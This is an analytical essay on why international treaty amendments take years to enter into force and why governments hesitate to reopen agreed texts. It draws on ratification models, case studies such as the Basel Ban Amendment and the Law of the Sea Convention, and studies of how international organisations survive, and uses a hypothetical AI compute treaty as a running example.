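Some amendments give particular countries a strong reason not to ratify them. In 1986, the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted an amendment to its constitution that would abolish the permanent seats of ten major industrial states on its governing body. The amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the ILO's members, including at least five of the ten that would lose their permanent seats. The ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (2025) still listed it as "not in force" 39 years after its adoption.

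### A model of the wait

A simple model shows how the number of acceptances required affects the wait. Suppose that each of *n* parties ratifies at a random time, independently of the others, and takes *m* years on average. Suppose also that a party that has not yet ratified is as likely to do so in any given month as in any other. (Statisticians call such waiting times exponentially distributed.)

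The average wait for the first acceptance is *m*/*n* years, because any of the *n* parties can supply it. After that, *n* − 1 parties remain, so the next acceptance takes another *m*/(*n* − 1) years, and so on. Adding up the first *k* waits gives the expected time until the *k*-th acceptance:

*m*(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*, and H₀ = 0.

The table applies the formula to parties that take three years on average to accept an amendment. The last column also gives each party a 2% chance of never accepting it.

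| Acceptances needed | Expected wait if every party eventually accepts | Chance of ever reaching the threshold if each party has a 2% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 0.7 years | Over 99.9% |
| 67 of 100 | 3.3 years | Over 99.9% |
| 75 of 100 | 4.1 years | Over 99.9% |
| 90 of 100 | 6.8 years | Over 99.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 15.6 years | 13% |
| 5 of 5 | 6.85 years | 90% |

Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters adds less than a year, but requiring all 100 parties to accept makes the wait 15.6 years, nearly five times as long as under the two-thirds rule. More than half of that time is spent waiting for the last ten parties. Refusal matters even more under unanimity. Although each party is 98% likely to accept, the chance that all 100 do is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

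Ratification can also take longer when an amendment needs every country in a small group than when it needs a large majority. Waiting for five specific countries to ratify takes about twice as long as waiting for any 67 of 100.

The same model helps distinguish refusal from delay. With 100 parties, each with a 2% chance of refusing, about five or six would still not have ratified after ten years, and most of those would be slow rather than unwilling. After twenty years, nearly every willing party would have ratified, so any still missing would almost certainly be refusing.

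### Nine amendments

The following nine amendments cover different subjects and thresholds, and include one fast case and two still pending. They are hand-picked, and long delays tend to make an amendment well known, so the typical wait is probably shorter than the table suggests. The dates for the IMF, nuclear material and medicines amendments are as generally published. For the others, the current status comes from notices by the depositary or organisation concerned, or from an official treaty database.

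| Amendment | Adopted | Acceptances needed | Entry into force | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | October 2016 | 20 parties | January 2019 | 2.2 |
| IMF quota reform | December 2010 | Three-fifths of members, with 85% of the votes | January 2016 | 5.1 |
| Doha Amendment on emission targets | December 2012 | Three-quarters of parties (144) | December 2020 | 8.1 |
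| Nuclear material amendment | July 2005 | Two-thirds of parties | May 2016 | 10.8 |
| World Trade Organization's TRIPS amendment on exporting generic medicines | December 2005 | Two-thirds of members | January 2017 | 11.1 |
| Protocol on liability for hazardous cargo at sea | April 2010 | 12 states with enough shipping and cargo | November 2027 (date now fixed) | 17.6 |
| Basel Ban Amendment on hazardous waste | September 1995 | Three-quarters of the parties in 1995 (66 of 87) | December 2019 | 24.2 |
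| London Protocol amendment on exporting carbon dioxide | October 2009 | Two-thirds of current parties (38 of 56) | Not in force in August 2026 | At least 16.8 |
| ILO constitutional amendment | June 1986 | Two-thirds of members (125 of 187), including five of ten industrial states | Not in force in August 2025 | At least 39 |

The Kigali Amendment entered into force quickly largely because it needed only 20 ratifications from a treaty with nearly 200 parties. It received them within 13 months, according to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). Under its own terms, the amendment could not take effect before January 2019, by which time 65 countries had ratified it, as IISD reported in *Kigali Amendment enters into force bringing promise of reduced global warming* (2019).

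A low threshold did not make the slowest countries ratify sooner. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan ratified only in the autumn of 2025, about nine years after adoption. As an incentive to join, the drafters included new restrictions on trade with countries outside the amendment, which will apply from 2033 if at least 70 parties have ratified.

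Requiring only a few ratifications does not guarantee speed. The 2010 protocol on hazardous cargo revised a 1996 convention that had never entered into force. It needed only 12 states, but four of them had to have large merchant fleets, and importers in the ratifying states had to receive at least 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo a year. The protocol took until 29 May 2026 to meet these conditions, according to *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), a notice from the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. It will enter into force 18 months after that date.

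The number of acceptances an amendment needs can rise as more countries join the treaty. This happened with the London Protocol, which restricts dumping at sea. Its 2009 amendment would let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under another country's seabed. The protocol had 37 parties in 2009 and has 56 now, according to *From barrier to enabler*, an article by Zero Emissions Platform, a European group that promotes carbon storage. The amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which was 25 countries in 2009 and is 38 today. Sixteen had accepted it by August 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. It was still 22 acceptances short, only three fewer than nearly 17 years earlier.

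The parties to the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste, faced the same problem and changed how they counted ratifications. Their 1995 Ban Amendment forbids developed countries to export such waste to developing ones. About 60 parties ratified it in the first ten years, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Basel Convention*, but only two did so from 2006 to 2008. Meanwhile, the number of ratifications required kept rising as new members joined the convention.

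In 2011, the parties agreed that only countries that had belonged to the convention in 1995 would count towards the threshold. Under the decision, available on the treaty database InforMEA, this reading does not oblige any country to ratify. Indonesia and Switzerland led a campaign for ratification, and the secretariat helped struggling countries. Croatia provided the last of the 66 required ratifications in September 2019. By then the convention had 187 parties, so the old method would have required 141 acceptances, and the amendment would have been more than 40 short.

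The 24-year wait for the Basel Convention's amendment to enter into force did less harm than it might have. Many developed countries had already banned exports and many developing countries had banned imports, according to the convention secretariat's statement *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). But countries acting alone could not have lifted an over-strict treaty rule, such as the London Protocol's bar on carbon dioxide exports.

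### Where the model goes wrong

The Doha Amendment follows the waiting-time model fairly closely. It took 7.8 years to collect 144 acceptances from 192 parties, which implies that the average party would take about 5.7 years. At that rate, about 125 parties should have accepted by November 2018, and the actual number was 122 (IISD, 2018). But this is one case, and a reasonable fit in the middle is more likely because the model was fitted to the final date.

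The model predicts early ratifications too soon because it assumes a party can ratify the day after adoption. With an average ratification time of three years, it predicts that the first 20 of the Kigali Amendment's nearly 200 potential ratifiers would finish in about four months, but they took 13. Even an enthusiastic government needs time to prepare documents and get them through parliament.

Parties also accept amendments at different speeds. Suppose half of 100 parties take one year on average and the other half take five. The overall average is still three years, and the 67th acceptance arrives after about 2.6 years, sooner than before. But the last acceptance arrives after about 22 years instead of 15.6, because it depends on the slow half. Using a single average for all parties therefore understates how much harder unanimity is.

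A government may refuse to accept a costly limit until its rivals do. If every important government reasons this way, none of them ratifies, although all would be willing to do so together. The model excludes this more serious problem by assuming that parties act independently and that each will eventually accept. Drafters can reduce the risk by making an amendment take effect only when all the main rivals have ratified, but this gives each of those countries a veto.

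Governments can also speed up ratification by pressing each other to meet a deadline, and a country that sees most of its neighbours ratify may follow. Pressure has also turned refusals into acceptances, as in the European Union's second referendums. If each of 28 member states had an independent 2% chance of refusing for good, a treaty change would fail 43% of the time. The Union's actual record is better, partly because the other governments respond to a "no" by negotiating with the country concerned.

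Interest in an amendment can change long after its adoption. Six of the London Protocol amendment's 16 acceptances came in 2024 and 2025, as more countries planned to capture carbon dioxide and send it abroad for storage. Clean Energy Wire's *German lawmakers pave way for CO2 export and offshore storage* reports that Germany's parliament voted in 2026 to ratify the amendment and to change the country's own ban on dumping at sea. For most of the 16 years before that vote, many parties had no carbon dioxide to export and little reason to use parliamentary time on the subject.

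### What studies of ratification have found

Korula measured how long 30 European countries and the European Community took to accept 61 environmental treaties adopted after 1972. The average was 4.2 years, with the Nordic countries averaging 3.5 and the rest of Europe 4.3. A treaty's subject mattered more than the region. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, and those on pollution of rivers and seas took 5.2.

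Korula found no significant difference in ratification speed between East and West. She had expected the communist states of Eastern Europe to be faster, since their parliaments merely approved what the ruling party had decided. She suggests that rivalry within the communist bureaucracies took as much time as parliamentary debate did in the West. If so, removing parliament from the process would not necessarily make ratification quick.

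The 4.2-year average is only a rough guide to *m* in the model. Korula left out treaties that had not yet entered into force, such as the Law of the Sea Convention, and averaged only over the treaties that each country had accepted. Both choices remove the worst delays. But she counted from adoption to the date when the treaty bound the country, so a country that ratified promptly appears slow if it had to wait for others to ratify. These biases work in opposite directions, and the published average does not show which is larger.

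In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz tested whether taking part in a negotiation makes a government ratify sooner, using 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and data on 193 states. They distinguished ratification from signature, which only indicates a government's support for a text. They measured participation by the size of each country's mission to the UN and estimated its effect on how quickly countries signed and ratified, controlling for wealth, democracy, region and treaty subject.

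Each additional diplomat at a country's UN mission raised the likelihood of signing by 0.8% to 1.9%, depending on which other factors the estimate included, but had no significant effect on ratification. Mission size is a crude measure because a diplomat in New York may have nothing to do with a particular treaty, so Elsig and Milewicz repeated the test on 13 prominent treaties for which they could find lists of delegates. Each extra delegate raised the likelihood of signing by 1.5% to 5.3%. A link with ratification appeared in one version of the analysis but disappeared when they added more controls.

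One explanation for the gap between signing and ratifying is that diplomats become attached to a text they helped to write and feel bound by the compromises they made with colleagues. They can persuade their own ministry to sign, but ratification involves parliaments, opposition parties and interest groups that did not take part in the negotiations. After the attacks of September 2001, the number of countries that had signed a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131 within three months, but many of the signatories took much longer to ratify it. Strong support at a negotiating conference is therefore a poor guide to how soon an amendment will take effect.

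Elsig and Milewicz also tested a general index of domestic political constraints, which rises with the number of independent institutions that can block a decision. The index had no significant effect on signature or ratification, while more democratic countries were more likely to sign and ratify treaties. Together with Korula's comparison of East and West, this is some evidence against the assumption that countries with more domestic checks are always slower. But the index does not measure the specific hurdles for treaties, such as the Senate's two-thirds vote, and the study excluded treaties that only adjusted an existing one. Small technical amendments may follow a different pattern, either because they attract less opposition or because nobody puts them on the agenda.

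*Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines how long countries took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. Countries were slower to ratify treaties with more strongly binding obligations, but faster when treaties had more precise rules or gave more authority to outside bodies, for example to interpret the rules or settle disputes. Countries may therefore ratify an amendment that clarifies a vague rule faster than one that turns a recommendation into a duty.

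Countries in rivalries with other states also took longer to ratify, while there was only weak evidence that alliance members ratified faster. Disarmament treaties depend on the participation of rivals, so the countries whose ratification matters most to an amendment are likely to be the slowest to ratify it.

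## Why governments avoid reopening an agreed text

Many faults in a treaty never reach a vote or a parliament because no government proposes to correct them. Governments can agree in private that a clause is wrong and still leave it alone, because proposing to change it would give every other party an opening to propose changes of its own.

### What a correction can cost its sponsor

Large treaties are usually package deals. Governments trade concessions across several disputed subjects, a practice called issue linkage, and then accept or reject the result as a whole. Delegations negotiated the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea this way, according to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's report *UNCLOS* (2022). For example, coastal states gained control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from their shores, while naval and shipping powers gained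 guaranteed passage through straits.

A treaty clause that looks wrong by itself may be a concession that one group of states made in exchange for another clause. If a government asks to change it, the states that benefit from it can ask to take back whatever they gave up to get it.

Even parties that don't mind a correction can demand concessions for accepting it. Suppose one party to the AI treaty has large medical laboratories and sponsors a higher compute limit, which is worth 10 to it in whatever unit it uses to compare gains and losses. The other parties are indifferent, but each is a veto player, so each can ask for something in return for its vote. The sponsor would still gain if it gave up 6 to win over one party. If ten parties ask for 2 each, it would have to give up 20, and it does better to keep the low limit. The ten would have gained more by asking for less, but each decides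 separately what to ask for and may not know what the others are asking.

Renegotiating a treaty also takes years of diplomats' time. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention involved 160 countries and lasted from 1973 to 1982. An earlier conference on the same subject, in 1960, produced no agreement. Even a supplement to the Convention, on marine life in the high seas, took governments from 2018 to 2023 to negotiate. In a small foreign ministry, the same few officials cover many treaties, so reopening one means neglecting others. A government that proposes a revision has to commit this time and staff whether or not the talks succeed.

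### A correction worth 10 and a clause worth 40

The largest danger is that the parties end up with a worse text than the one they have. Suppose the sponsor also values the AI treaty's inspection clause, which lets inspectors visit its rivals' data centres, at 40. Talks on the compute limit would certainly deliver the correction, but there is a 30% chance that the rivals would use them to get rid of inspections. The expected value of reopening the treaty is then:

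10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2

The sponsor therefore drops the idea, despite a 70% chance of gaining 10 and losing nothing. Reopening is worthwhile only if the risk to the inspection clause is below 25%. That limit falls to 15% if the talks have only a 60% chance of producing the correction, and to 10% if they also use time and staff worth 2 to the sponsor.

This calculation explains why one party would avoid reopening a treaty, but not why all of them would. When one party loses a clause, another usually gains, and the rivals in the example have good reason to want talks. All the parties can fear reopening a treaty only if the talks might wreck something they all value, such as near-universal membership, or if governments dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain.

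The answer changes if the parties agree in advance to discuss only the compute limit. If this cuts the risk to the inspection clause to 5%, reopening is worth 8 to the sponsor. Much of the debate about reopening real treaties is about whether anyone could enforce such a restriction on the agenda.

### Why durability makes bargaining harder

Governments also bargain harder over a correction they expect to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, developed this argument in response to the theory that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of losing the other side's cooperation deters cheating. Fearon accepted that this makes agreements easier to enforce, but pointed out that states must first choose which agreement to enforce. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more each gains by holding out for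 its preferred version.

His model has two states and two possible agreements. Both states prefer either agreement to none, but each has a different favourite. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose something every year until one does. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. A state that holds out accepts losses now for a chance of better terms over the whole life of the agreement. If it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the possible gain is large and the losses from waiting seem small.

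Suppose, as a simple case, that each state gains 1 a year more from its own preferred agreement than from its rival's. Without an agreement, each is *c* a year worse off than it would be under its rival's preferred agreement. Let *r* be the discount rate, the share by which a state marks down a benefit for each year it has to wait. If neither side gives in at once, Fearon's formula for the expected delay reduces to 1/(2*cr*) years.

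| Discount rate | Expected delay if having no agreement costs each state 5 a year | Expected delay if it costs each state 1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 25 years |

In Fearon's example, a 10% discount rate and a cost of 5 a year give a 63% chance of agreement within the first year. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay. He also found that states settle sooner if the benefits of cooperating last only a limited time.

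Fearon built the model for new agreements and noted that it also fits a renegotiation in which cooperation has already broken down. When a working treaty has a faulty clause, the parties keep the treaty's other benefits while they argue. They therefore lose less by waiting, which prolongs the dispute, as the last column shows. Suppose every party wants to raise the compute limit from 1 unit, but half of them want 5 and half want 50. If they expect the new figure to stand for thirty years, both camps have reason to hold out, and the limit stays at 1. They would have less at stake if they expected to revise the figure again in three years. A strict amendment clause can therefore make each amendment harder to negotiate, because everyone expects the result to last.

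The model's assumption that only two agreements are possible matters a great deal, because real negotiators can usually compromise. In standard models that allow compromise, negotiators who know what the other side would accept settle at once, however long the agreement will last. When the two sides are unsure of each other's limits, theory allows for anything from immediate agreement to a long standoff. Fearon therefore predicted long delays in only some negotiations, and he listed other causes, including technical complexity and the time it takes to build support at home. In the case studies he reviewed, governments often struggled at least as much over who should concede as over whether the other side would cheat, which fits his general picture.

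### The law of the sea

The House of Lords committee asked its witnesses whether governments should renegotiate the Law of the Sea Convention. Every witness said that governments could not or should not, although the committee saw obvious gaps in the text. The drafters did not foresee uncrewed ships, for instance, and the convention does not settle whether a country's maritime zones shrink when rising seas move its coastline.

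Malcolm Evans, a law professor, called renegotiating the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea a "high-risk strategy" because states would have to make "trade-offs and concessions in all possible directions". Irini Papanicolopulu and two colleagues warned that new powers could use the talks to upset the balance states had reached in 1982. The British government said renegotiating "risks undoing the careful balance struck in the existing text", along with "many of the benefits we currently enjoy". The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee concluded that the Convention needed updating, but that "any renegotiation would be dangerous".

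The British government's mention of benefits shows that it liked much of the text. Its fear of reopening the text could still be sincere, as in the worked example, where the sponsor holds back because it values another clause at 40. The fear would be an excuse if the government were content with the faulty clause itself. One way to test this is to see whether a government pursues the same correction without reopening the old text, since a government content with the fault would resist that too.

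Many states pass this test on rising seas. The International Law Association's *ILA Resolution 1/2024* (2024) noted a significant change in what states say and do, which supports reading the Convention as letting coastal states keep their existing zones. Britain's record in 2022 was mixed. It was pushing for an ambitious supplement on marine life in the high seas, but it maintained that the annual meetings of the Convention's parties had no authority to discuss substance. Andrew Serdy, another law professor, told the committee that this was wrong and that the parties could use the meetings to agree on how to interpret the text.

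The Convention's amendment procedures were also an obstacle, and two witnesses called them "too cumbersome to be useful". The simplified procedure lets a single party block a proposal, and an ordinary amendment does not bind parties that have not accepted it. The case shows that governments and experts fear reopening the text, but with both obstacles present, it can't show how often they would amend it without that fear.

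Governments had already rewritten one part of the Convention. Most industrial countries had stayed out of the treaty because of Part XI, which dealt with mining the deep seabed. By the end of 1993, the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all of them from developing countries. In July 1994, governments adopted an "implementing agreement" that, in Evans's words, "threw out" Part XI and "more or less rewrote it". Most industrial countries then joined, although the United States still has not.

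Governments renegotiated Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because leaving it unchanged had become the worse option. Without a new Part XI, developing countries would have had a seabed mining system that most of the countries with the money and technology to mine had not joined. The Convention was also not yet in force, so its parties had fewer established benefits to lose. The talks covered only the seabed, so they did not reopen the bargain between coastal states and shipping powers.

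### The Refugee Convention

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines who is a refugee and what host countries owe them. Its central rule, non-refoulement, forbids governments from returning refugees to a place where they would face persecution. But the convention contains no mechanism for sharing responsibility among countries and little guidance on how governments should decide who qualifies.

In September 2025, the Migration Policy Institute's *Mending, Not Ending, the Refugee Convention Could Save the Protection System* proposed a new protocol to fill some of these gaps. The institute, a research organisation in Washington, wanted rules for refugees who move on from the first safe country they reach, a plan for mass displacement, and more money for the main host countries. It acknowledged that suggesting any reform had "long been taboo" because people feared what they might lose.

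A few weeks later, Filippo Grandi, then the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, gave governments the opposite advice. In *High Commissioner's Opening Statement to the 76th plenary session*, Grandi (2025) said that "in an environment where everything is highly politicized", reopening the Convention for negotiation "would be a catastrophic error". He thought it would lead governments to pursue approaches that don't work and would make the problem harder to solve.

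The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies (CGRS), a legal research and advocacy group in California, replied to the institute in *We Must Reaffirm not “Reform” the Refugee Convention* (2025). It argued that negotiating even a narrow protocol "would open up any and all aspects of existing refugee law". The United States had just announced its own principles for changing the asylum system, and CGRS objected that they left out non-refoulement. It also warned that talks would drain the resources of the UN refugee agency, whose funds Grandi expected to fall by about a quarter in 2025.

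Both critics also liked the text as it was. Grandi said that the difficulty was "one of implementation, not of principles". CGRS opposed all three proposed changes on their merits, even if negotiators could somehow limit the talks to those subjects. Both would probably have opposed a new protocol even if it had posed no risk to the rest of the treaty. The Migration Policy Institute's position is better evidence of the fear, because the institute wants the law to change and still advises against renegotiating the main text, which it expects would be "complex, time-consuming, and risky".

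Both sides in this argument cite the 1967 protocol to the Refugee Convention. The Convention covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, and it let states exclude refugees from events outside Europe. The protocol removed the date limit and most of the geographical limits. The refugee agency first submitted an expert report to its executive committee. It then asked governments one by one which provisions they could accept, and drew up a short proposal that already had broad support. Governments adopted it 21 months after the process began.

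The institute sees this as a model of targeted reform. CGRS replies that the protocol fundamentally changed the Convention, so nobody can assume that a protocol will stay small. Both descriptions are accurate, since a short text greatly widened the treaty's reach. The refugee agency lowered the risk before formal talks began. In the worked example, the equivalent would be learning that no rival intended to attack the inspection clause. The institute doubts that governments could fully repeat the process now, because the subject divides them so much.

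Governments can change their behaviour even when the text stays closed. The Week's *UNHCR official warns 1951 refugee convention increasingly under threat* (2025) reported that several countries have moved to suspend asylum applications, though the Convention's wording has not changed. The institute argues that states denied a legal way to change the rules may abandon the Convention entirely. If so, a defender of the treaty has to weigh the 30% chance of losing a clause in negotiations against the chance of losing it anyway if the text stays closed.

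### How often governments renegotiate

Bilateral investment treaties give a rough idea of how often governments reopen agreements when only two of them have to consent. In these treaties, each government promises to protect the other country's investors and usually lets them take disputes to international arbitration. Renegotiation should be relatively easy because no other parties can add demands or seek concessions in return for their consent.

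Governments seldom renegotiate investment treaties. *When do states renegotiate investment agreements* (Haftel and Thompson, 2018) tracks 2,043 of these treaties up to 2010 and lists 177 renegotiations. In an average year, governments renegotiated 0.6% of the treaties. Around 60% of the renegotiations produced a new treaty, and the rest amended the old one. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) reports that governments had renegotiated or terminated about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements.

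Low renegotiation rates do not prove that governments were afraid to reopen these treaties, because many may have been satisfied with them or unaware of their faults. Haftel and Thompson found good evidence that governments were unaware. In the 1990s, governments often signed investment treaties without studying what the clauses meant in practice, and learned about them when an investor brought a claim. The statistical model predicts that governments renegotiate about 15% of treaties within thirty years if the parties have faced no recent claims, and about 25% if they have faced at least three in the previous three years. A rise in claims worldwide had no such effect, so governments seem to have learned from their own cases rather than from those of others.

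Renegotiation was also more likely after a government's ideology changed or when one party had recently joined the European Union. These are correlations, but the link with claims remained under several statistical methods and with controls for the treaty's age and the number of treaties each country had.

Nearly all these treaties also let either side withdraw or renegotiate after a fixed period, usually ten years, so a government that wants a change can threaten to leave if its partner insists on keeping the old text. India, for example, announced that it would try to terminate or renegotiate more than 50 of its investment treaties. Large treaties often allow withdrawal too, but a party that leaves one gives up its arrangements with every other member.

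However, Laurens and colleagues found that environmental treaties with many members are not always changed less often. Many of these treaties have regular meetings and lists designed to be updated, so their parties can make small changes without reopening the main bargain.

### Reopening a statute

Legislators face the same danger, because a bill to repair one section of a statute lets opponents try to amend the others. The US Senate's rules often allow amendments that have nothing to do with the bill. Supporters of the statute may therefore decide to put up with the fault. A senator who values another section at 40 can make the same calculation as the treaty's sponsor and decide not to reopen the statute.

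A legislative majority can usually control the risk better. In the British House of Commons, amendments must fall within the scope of the bill, and a government with a majority can vote down those it dislikes. In the US House of Representatives, the majority normally decides in advance which amendments members may offer. If such controls cut the risk of losing the valued section from 30% to 5%, the repair becomes worthwhile. A majority also doesn't have to make concessions to win every opponent's consent. The European Union, whose governments and parliament pass most laws by majority, has already amended its 2024 AI Act.

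Fearon's argument also applies less strongly to a statute that the next parliament can reverse. At a discount rate of 5%, a gain of 1 a year is worth about 4.3 today if it lasts five years and about 15.4 if it lasts thirty. A party that expects to win the next election therefore has less reason to hold out for perfect terms now.

This advantage shrinks where statutes are hard to change. When neither party controls both chambers of Congress and the presidency, an American statute can last for decades, and both sides know this when they negotiate. They have the same reason as treaty negotiators to hold out for better terms, and a sponsor who wants a small correction has the same reason as a government to avoid reopening the text.

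## Secretariats, national laws and industries that depend on a treaty

Voting rules, ratification and the fear of reopening a bargain can obstruct a correction from the day a treaty enters into force. Other obstacles build up over time as the treaty's secretariat hires staff, parliaments write the treaty's rules into national law, and companies spend money to comply. However, a secretariat can also help governments notice a faulty rule and agree on a remedy.

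### What the staff have to defend

A secretariat has no vote on amendments, but its staff prepare the meetings, write the background papers and often know the subject better than the delegates. If they would lose work, money or status because of a change, they have a motive to slow it down and some means of doing so.

Barnett and Finnemore (1999) argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that international officials develop agendas of their own, and that the habits that make a bureaucracy powerful can also make it fail. This challenged the assumption that governments will close any organisation that stops being useful. A bureaucracy works by applying general rules impersonally, but its officials can come to care more about the rules than about what the rules are for, and stop responding to changes in the outside world.

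Suppose the secretariat of an AI treaty has spent ten years building a system to measure training compute, and researchers then find that compute is a poor guide to danger. The staff have built their expertise and procedures around the old measure, and many of their jobs depend on it. Officials who believe in the measure may defend it as hard as those worried about their salaries.

Barnett and Finnemore relied on theory and case studies, so they show how a secretariat could obstruct change but not how often secretariats do so. Staff also don't always benefit from keeping the existing rule. Some sociologists expect staff whose task is complete to look for new tasks that justify keeping the organisation open. Such staff might welcome an amendment that gives them more to do and resist one that abolishes inspections.

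### How long international organisations last

Staff cannot always keep an international organisation open. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Their average age at closure was 23 years, and 22% had lasted less than a decade. The 23-year average excludes organisations that are still running, so it is not a typical lifespan. Global organisations closed less often than regional ones (28% compared with 41%).

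An organisation can also stay open and achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations that aimed at free trade among their members. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and similar factors predicted. If it was active but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a "zombie". About 52% were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead. Low trade can have many causes outside a secretariat's control, so the zombie label is rough. In a later policy brief, Gray proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record instead.

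In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) found that, in a sample of 150 organisations, those with more than 50 staff were less likely to close without a successor or a merger. They found no significant effect on such closures from any other factor they tested, including wars between members, economic decline, and treaty clauses that allowed amendment or withdrawal.

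| Study | Organisations | Years covered | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 of all types | 1815–2015 | 39% closed, including those replaced or merged |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 of all types | 1815–2014 | 24% died, 11% were replaced, 6% joined another organisation |
| Gray | 70 economic | 1948–2013 | 52% alive, 38% zombies, 10% dead |

The link between staff size and survival fits the idea that officials fight for their organisation, but it could also arise because governments give more staff to organisations they value and would keep anyway. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and do not try to settle it. They also had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. If they found descriptions of an organisation but no sign of a large staff, they classed it as small. This could exaggerate the link,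 since closed organisations tend to leave thinner records.

Gray's results suggest that weak secretariats may be a bigger problem than self-interested ones. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently of member governments, and if their headquarters were in a city where skilled people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for working there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, where the supplement was 25% in 2007. A report that CARICOM commissioned found that the organisation had trouble attracting applicants for senior posts. An understaffed secretariat is less able to spot a faulty rule or prepare an amendment, even if nobody there opposes the change.

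An organisation's survival is also a poor measure of how rigid its rules are, since some organisations last because governments revise them thoroughly. A European commission founded in 1856 managed shipping on the lower Danube, with its own ships and treasury. After the First World War, the victors expelled Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the commission but kept it in place.

Other organisations close because governments cannot revise them. Of the 218 closures Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted, 61 involved a successor that took over some or all of the work. Scientific and technical organisations were especially likely to end through replacement or merger. She suggests that their members still wanted to cooperate but needed a restructuring that normal reform procedures could not deliver, so they wrote a new treaty to correct the old one.

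### Meetings and information

Laurens and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they counted changes to treaties rather than closures of organisations. Their theory is that governments revise a treaty after learning something they did not know when they negotiated it, such as how the environment is changing or what other governments now want. Regular meetings should therefore lead to more revisions, since they give governments new information and an occasion to act on it.

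To test this, they recorded whether each of their 371 environmental treaties had set up regular meetings of government representatives. They call treaties with such meetings more "institutionalised", but the measure does not cover permanent staff. They then compared rates of change in the same way as for amendment clauses. In the table, a value of 2 means treaties with the feature changed at twice the rate of similar treaties without it.

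| Feature of the treaty | All changes | New protocols only | Amendments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings of governments | 1.67 (not significant) | 3.40 | 4.59 |
| A formal role for outside experts, groups or the public | 0.64 (not significant) | 1.21 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Main purpose is to create an international organisation | 0.91 (not significant) | 0.72 (not significant) | 0.69 (not significant) |
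| No original signatory has ratified, compared with all of them | 26 | 86 | 67 |

Regular meetings had a large effect on protocols and on amendments when Laurens and colleagues analysed them separately, but no significant effect when they combined the two. They attribute this to a few treaties that governments changed very often. The most frequently changed was the 1973 convention on pollution from ships. The data list it as having no regular meetings, although its parties use those of a committee of the UN's shipping agency. When Laurens and colleagues removed the extreme cases, the effect on protocols and amendments combined became significant. The evidence that meetings help is therefore fairly good, although governments that expect to revise a treaty may also be more likely to schedule meetings.

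The ratification figures look so large because they compare two extremes. In the model for all changes, a treaty would change about 39% faster if the share of its original signatories that had not ratified it were ten percentage points higher. Governments that stay out of a treaty signal that something is wrong with it, and they can bargain over the terms for joining. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because it offered poorer countries no money or technology. In 1990, the parties adopted an amendment that created a fund for developing countries, and China and India then joined.

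A secretariat can help governments revise a treaty by supplying information and running the meetings. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, the secretariat recommends which species to add to or remove from the protected lists, and the parties vote on its advice. Only a few countries trade in any given species, so most governments have no direct stake and can support the secretariat's recommendation against the few that would lose money. Under a 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, findings from a shared monitoring programme helped governments turn a vague duty to reduce pollution into specific limits in later protocols.

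Staff can also do work that governments cannot. Johnson (2014) reports that international officials tend to help design new organisations when governments lack the scientific or technical expertise. Debre and Dijkstra add that officials may broker compromises between members to keep their organisation relevant. Their expertise also gives them influence over which changes governments consider. Staff are therefore most likely to help with corrections that leave their role intact, such as a new figure for the compute limit, and least likely to help with those that would make their work unnecessary.

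### National laws that must match the treaty

A treaty that regulates companies or individuals usually works through national law. If a treaty contains an error and sixty parliaments have passed statutes to implement it, the error exists in sixty legal systems. A parliament that repeals its own statute puts its country in breach of the treaty, and the error remains in the other fifty-nine systems.

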